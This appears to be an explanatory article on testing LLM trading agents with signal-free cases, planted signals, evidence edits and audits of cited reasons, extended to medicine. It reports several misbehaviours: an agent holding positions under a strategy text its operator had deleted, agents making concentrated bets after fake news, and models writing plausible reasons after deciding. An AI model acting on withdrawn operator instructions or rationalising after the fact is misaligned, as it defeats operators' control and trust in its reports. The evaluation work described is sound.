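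Random signs also remove the market's tendency to rise. If prices rise on average, buying at random makes money, so abstaining isn't the best response. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B that reads social-media posts before a company's earnings report and can override a simple trading rule. When the rule stayed out of the market, the shares still gained an average of 0.67% over three days, after an adjustment for risk, so an agent that bought before every such report would have looked skilled.

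Simulated markets give the evaluator more control. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proposes running a whole workflow, from preparing data to taking positions, in five simulated markets. One contains plain random noise. Two have realistic changes in volatility but no predictable direction. In the fourth, a common factor moves returns but no strategy has any alpha. In the fifth, recorded prices bounce between the bid and ask prices, which creates reversals that nobody can trade at a profit. A workflow that keeps finding significant profits on later data from these markets probably has a fault, such as a data leak.

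Nikolopoulos sets the cut-off for each market by repeatedly simulating the workflow. A leak in the workflow could raise that cut-off too, so a fixed limit on false alarms is safer. The evaluator should also score the agent's final claim or action, not its best intermediate result. An agent that finds a high t-statistic among 100 noise predictors is at fault only if it presents that result as evidence.

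The instructions have to let models abstain. Ishikawa and colleagues' original prompt asked models to explain the regularity in each number series, even the random ones, which implied that every series had one.

Some signal-free test cases should contain features that attract agents in practice. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a study of two groups of live agents, found that they opened positions after sharp one-hour rises about 2.5 times as often as they would have if they had traded at random times. On average, the price rose 1.37% in the four hours before a trade and fell 0.07% in the four hours after it, a fall that could easily be chance. A random series that has just risen sharply is therefore probably a harder test than one that has been flat.

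### Planted signals

The evaluator plants a signal by generating outcomes from a known formula and giving the agent enough information to work out the best response. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from five families a table of past cases, each with several yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and had them judge a new case whose outcome was missing. The researchers set the true probability of a "yes" in the new case anywhere from 2% to 98% and controlled how strongly the features were related to the outcome.

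The problem must also specify the gains and losses from each action. Otherwise the best response depends on unstated assumptions, as it did when Mai and colleagues asked people and models to choose between two companies. Asking for both a probability and an action also helps. If an agent estimates a 52% chance of a rise and then stakes half its fund on it, the estimate may be right but the position is too large.

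The standard for the probability is Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(H\mid y)}{P(\text{not }H\mid y)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(y\mid H)}{P(y\mid \text{not }H)}$$

where $H$ is a hypothesis and $y$ a new observation. Suppose one indicator in five is right 55% of the time and the others are coin flips. A correct call multiplies the odds that an indicator is real by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. Three correct calls in a row raise the probability only from 20% to 25%, so an agent that is convinced by then has gone much too far.

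*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies this standard after each experiment, comparing the model's probabilities with those from Bayes' rule. It gets the model's probabilities either by asking the model for them or by reading its token probabilities. It also measures how much the difference from Bayes' rule hurts the agent's performance as it chooses further experiments.

### Changes that should not matter

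An agent's decision should stay the same if the evaluator reorders the evidence or replaces one invented company name with another. Since an agent's output is partly random, the evaluator first reruns the unchanged case many times to see how often the decision changes by chance. Only changes beyond that rate count against the agent.

Real names are harder to swap because the agent can infer a company's industry and size from its name. The test case therefore has to include any legitimate information the agent would have gotten from the original name.

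A more demanding version adds an irrelevant past case to the agent's memory, such as a profit warning caused by a strike when the current one was caused by weak demand. The evaluator can also keep a relevant past case and change only its outcome. If true average returns differ between situations by a tenth as much as single outcomes vary, one past case should get a weight of about 1%. Changing its outcome from a 1% profit to a 1% loss should then lower the agent's expected return by only about 0.02 percentage points. An agent that buys after seeing the profit and stays out after seeing the loss is giving too much weight to an outcome that was mostly luck.

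Chen and colleagues ran a related test by giving their agent posts about the wrong company. The agent had overridden the simple rule in 46.3% of its valid decisions with the right posts, but this fell to 2.9% with the wrong ones, so it mostly ignored irrelevant material. Removing company names brought the rate back up to 28.1%. The agent evidently relied on the names to decide whether posts were relevant, and often overrode the rule when the names were missing.

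### Changes that should matter

If the evaluator reverses strong evidence, the agent should reverse its trade or at least reduce it. FactFin, a system introduced by Li and colleagues in *Profit Mirage*, uses edits of this kind. The researchers tested five existing agents running on GPT-4o, using ten well-known US shares at 30 dates each between January 2022 and June 2023. They removed or altered important events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and changed technical indicators and company figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio.

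They used three measures. Prediction consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same after an edit. Confidence invariance is one minus the average change in confidence among those unchanged predictions. The input dependency score measures how far the whole set of probabilities moves:

$$D=\sum_a P_{\text{original}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{original}}(a)}{P_{\text{edited}}(a)}$$

where $a$ stands for each possible prediction. The score is zero if the edit changes nothing.

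| Agent | Unchanged predictions | Confidence invariance | Input dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| QuantAgent | 78% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| FinAgent | 72% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| FinCon | 71% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| TradingAgents | 69% | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly reciting memorised patterns, but a tendency to say "buy" could also explain the results. An agent that ignores the data and says "buy" at random 80% of the time and "hold" 20% of the time would make the same prediction before and after an edit in 68% of cases ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). Some edits may also have been too small to justify a different decision.

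A low score can also mislead. An agent that chose at random between buying, selling and holding would keep its prediction only a third of the time, and FactFin's strategies kept theirs in 24% to 34% of cases. FactFin writes trading rules as code, so its strategies aren't random, but this measure doesn't distinguish them from random choices. FactFin also uses the three measures to choose its strategies, so its good scores partly reflect that choice.

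The direction in which the agent's position changes is a better guide. Before each edit, the evaluator can predict whether the position should grow, shrink or reverse, then count how often the prediction is right. If an agent buys after a fall and also after an equal rise, the price change isn't the reason for the purchase. Zhang gives a related example in which a rule and its opposite both pass a backtest.

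*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) changed one part of a trading agent at a time and compared each result with an unchanged run over the same month. One test replaced real news with invented crises and breakthroughs but left prices unchanged. An agent that could choose its own tools gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news. One month of returns without trading costs reveals little about lasting harm, but the agent's positions are more informative. Its largest holding reached 39% of its portfolio without news, 80% with real news and 77% with fake news, so any dramatic story seems to have led to a concentrated bet.

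However, an agent that can't check a report may reasonably act on it. The evaluator could test inference by adding a company filing that contradicts the fake report. The agent should then notice the conflict and take a smaller position.

### Whether the agent could have known its reasons

The evaluator checks whether the agent had received each fact it cites before it made the decision. This requires a log of everything the agent saw. A reason fails if the fact became public after the decision, does not appear in the log, or was out of date. In the production study, one agent held 31 of 32 positions under a strategy text that its operator had deleted, and it was still citing the text three weeks later.

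Memory is harder to audit because an agent may use it without citing it. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract it with a method called FinCAD. The model processes each decision twice, once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and an instruction that encourages it to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the scores that the model gives each possible next token:

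$$P=\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{data}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{memory}}\big]$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The strength $\alpha$ rises when the model is unusually confident about one date compared with other dates for the same company. If the model is equally confident on every date, it may rate the company highly in general, and FinCAD subtracts little.

With FinCAD, an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B ended the years 2010 to 2020 with 45% less money than without it, on average across five famous shares. Its results for 2025, after the training data ended, hardly changed. One would expect this if FinCAD removed the model's memory of its training data. But even without FinCAD, the agent earned less on all five shares than someone who simply held them. The lower results may be partly due to the altered model owning less of shares that were rising.

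Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios before and after the cutoff. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without correction, 0.85 with FinCAD and 0.55 when codes replaced the names. The later ranking used one fund in one year, so its order was largely due to luck. All the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. FinCAD needs the score of every possible token, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

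### Whether the reasons drove the decision

A model can decide first and write a plausible reason afterwards. To check, the evaluator removes the cited fact, leaves everything else alone and runs the case again. If the decision stays the same, the fact probably didn't drive it. (If the agent gave two reasons and either was enough, the evaluator has to remove both.)

Chen and colleagues' agent passed a strong version of this check. When the researchers removed the social-media posts, the agent made the same decision as the simple rule on all 723 events. The posts must therefore have caused every override, although they may not have been useful.

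*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) varies a single input, giving the agent a true risk report, a placebo report or no report. An agent that uses the content should react to a true warning and ignore the placebo. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) delays an agent's trades by several days. The paper found that delays lowered returns and concluded that the agents had used current information. That test depends on returns, so it needs far more data than a test that compares decisions.

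Asking another model to grade the reasons is quicker but less reliable. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) had four models explain 1,000 decisions about cryptocurrency trades. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.35. They gave only 1.44 to 50 long, confident explanations that were wrong, but 50 short, correct explanations scored almost as low, at 1.54.

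The 50 short explanations may have lost points for containing no hedging rather than for their length, since one of the six criteria was how well an explanation handled uncertainty. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that the judges penalise explanations below about 60 words. But in their own data, Gemini wrote 84% of its ordinary explanations below that length and GPT-5.5 only 3%, and the two models' average scores differed by just 0.009.

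The judges agreed least on whether an explanation took account of limits on cash and risk. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.60 on the other criteria. When a new scoring guide required explicit arithmetic, GPT-5.5 gave lower scores, and Claude lost first place on this criterion to Qwen. A program should check any rule that it can check exactly. *LiveMACE* (2026) uses a program to find broken rules and asks a model only whether the agent recognised them.

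None of this shows that a valid reason is a good one. An agent might correctly report that a share has risen for three days and buy it for that reason, even though the rise predicts nothing. To find that mistake, the evaluator still needs to test the agent on cases that contain no signal.

### Judging choices on real outcomes

Developers will also want to know whether an agent chose well in real markets. Chen and colleagues' audit separates the agent's choice of events from its general habit of buying. It starts with the average gain from following the agent instead of the simple rule:

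$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_e (a_e-b_e)\,r_e$$

For each earnings report $e$, $a_e$ is the agent's position, $b_e$ is the rule's position and $r_e$ is the return. Events where the two positions agree contribute zero to $\hat V$. The audit keeps the number of each kind of override, such as buying when the rule stayed out, and assigns the overrides to eligible events at random. The average result over these random assignments is what the agent's trading style would earn without skill in choosing events. The selection value is $\hat V$ minus this average.

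The agent overrode the rule 310 times, and in 294 of these cases it bought when the rule called for no purchase. It gained 0.152% per event over the rule. Random overrides of the same kinds would have gained 0.258%, so the selection value, which is the agent's gain minus the random gain, was −0.106 percentage points. The agent did better than 32% of the random assignments, a result well within what chance could produce.

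The researchers tested the audit on simulated agents with and without skill. The skilled agents' purchases were followed by a gain 60% of the time, compared with 52.3% for random purchases, and the audit detected this skill in 78% of simulations. For agents without skill, the audit wrongly detected skill 5.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%, while the usual test against zero did so 11.6% of the time.

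With the real data, though, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting skill only if that skill was worth about 1.4% per override. Five years of trades at 44 companies were too few to detect a modest skill, so this audit can't replace tests with known answers.

### A worked evaluation

This example uses invented numbers. An agent sees how many of an indicator's last 250 calls on a share's direction were right, and decides how much to stake on the next call. According to its instructions, one indicator in five is right 55% of the time and the rest are right half the time, the share moves 1% up or down each day, and a trade costs 0.05%.

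After $k$ correct calls, the odds that the indicator is real are

$$0.25\times 1.1^{k}\times 0.9^{250-k}$$

If the matching probability is $P$, a trade gains $0.10\%\times P$ on average before costs. After costs, trading is profitable on average only if $P$ is above 50%, which requires at least 139 correct calls. Under its instructions, the agent must make its stake proportional to the expected gain after costs and use its full limit only if it is certain. The best stake is therefore $2P-1$ of the limit if $P$ is above 50%, and zero otherwise.

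The evaluator begins with signal-free cases, in which every indicator is a coin flip. About 4% of such records have 139 or more correct calls by luck. Even a perfect reasoner would trade on those, so the evaluator removes them before testing and draws 59 independent cases from the rest. The agent abstains in all 59. If its false-action rate were 5% or higher, the chance of this would be at most

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485$$

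If an agent makes no unjustified inferences in 59 independently sampled cases, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its rate of such inferences is below 5% for cases of this kind. Asking about one record 59 times would not support that conclusion, because the answers wouldn't be independent samples of different cases.

A single false action among the 59 would raise the upper limit to 7.8%. The evaluator couldn't then add cases until the agent passed, but could have planned from the start for 93 cases with one error allowed, or 124 with two. These larger tests are less likely to fail a good agent. An agent whose actual false-action rate is 1% would pass the 59-case test only 55% of the time, but the 124-case test 87% of the time.

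Next, the evaluator plants evidence of increasing strength. Suppose three agents have all passed the first test.

| Correct calls out of 250 | Probability the indicator is real | Best stake | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 135 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 140 | 59% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 145 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 150 | 91% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
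| 155 | 97% | 93% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Agent A never trades. Agent B starts trading at the right point but stakes its whole limit whether the evidence is weak or strong. Over the four records that justify a trade, the agents' stakes differ from the best stake by an average of 64 percentage points for A, 36 for B and 6 for C.

The evaluator then gives Agent C 100 new cases with 145 correct calls each. When the evaluator repeats the cases unchanged, the stake moves by more than 10 points in 12 of them. When the evaluator adds an unrelated profitable trade to the agent's memory, the stake moves that much in 30. The difference of 18 cases has a standard error of about 6, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Agent C reads evidence well but lets an irrelevant success affect its stakes, which the first two tests did not detect.

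### Objections to these tests

An agent that never acts passes every signal-free test, as Agent A did. Tests with planted signals expose it, but the evaluator has to compare its inaction with the best response to the same information, not with the best response in hindsight. Judging single missed trades can also mislead. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied trading programs trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one setting, they inserted trades that the programs seemed to have missed, then let each program continue as usual. Trades that turned out to be disadvantageous when inserted accounted for 99.3% of the apparent missed gain. Yet all 50 programs improved when they used a better trading rule throughout. An evaluator should therefore compare whole policies when one decision affects the next.

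Simulated noise may differ from real noise, so an agent might abstain on artificial data but still see patterns in a real chart. It might also recognise the artificial data as a test. Using real returns with randomised signs reduces this problem, and the evaluator can report the false-action rate separately for each kind of noise. If the rates differ, the highest is the safest guide. A failed test also needs investigation because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it can be a false alarm and doesn't identify the cause.

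Developers can also overfit to the tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent, each with a true false-action rate of 5%, on fresh sets of 59 cases. At least one version has a 63% chance of passing. A Bonferroni correction for 20 versions would require 117 cases without a false action. Evaluators therefore have to count the versions they test. A final set of cases used only once also protects them, as it does people testing a strategy. Nikolopoulos suggests publishing some settings of the simulated markets for development and keeping others secret for the final test.

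Passing the tests also doesn't mean an agent will make a profit. The tests can show that an agent would trade on noise, but not whether the market contains a usable signal. If there is none, an agent that weighs evidence correctly will rarely trade. Wang advises developers to use an agent to carry out a strategy whose edge they can already demonstrate, and to limit its cash and market exposure through both the prompt and the account.

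### Medicine and scientific analysis

Signal-free cases and planted signals carry over to other fields with few changes. In data from a medical trial, an evaluator can shuffle the record of which patients received the treatment. This removes any link between treatment and recovery but leaves each patient's age, symptoms and outcome intact. To plant an effect, the evaluator can simulate patients whose chance of recovery is ten percentage points higher with the treatment, and compare the agent's estimate of the effect with the best estimate from the same data. Nikolopoulos expects the basic logic to work outside trading but notes that each field needs its own measures and kind of noise.

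Abstaining is harder to define in medicine. A trader can hold cash and lose little, but a doctor who waits may harm the patient. Each test case therefore has to include the harm from both missed and unnecessary treatment. Medical experts also have to decide which changes to a case are irrelevant, such as the patient's name, and which should often affect the diagnosis, such as age and sex.

Removing or reversing evidence is a good way to test both AI agents that assist doctors and those that do research. An evaluator can change a blood test result from abnormal to normal, or delete the experiment that a conclusion depends on, and see whether the agent's confidence falls.

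Chen and colleagues' audit is the hardest to transfer to other fields. A small trade barely affects the price, so an evaluator can calculate what any other position would have earned. In medicine, an evaluator can't observe how a patient would have responded to a drug they didn't receive. Scoring the treatments that the agent didn't choose would require a randomised trial or a model of the missing outcomes.
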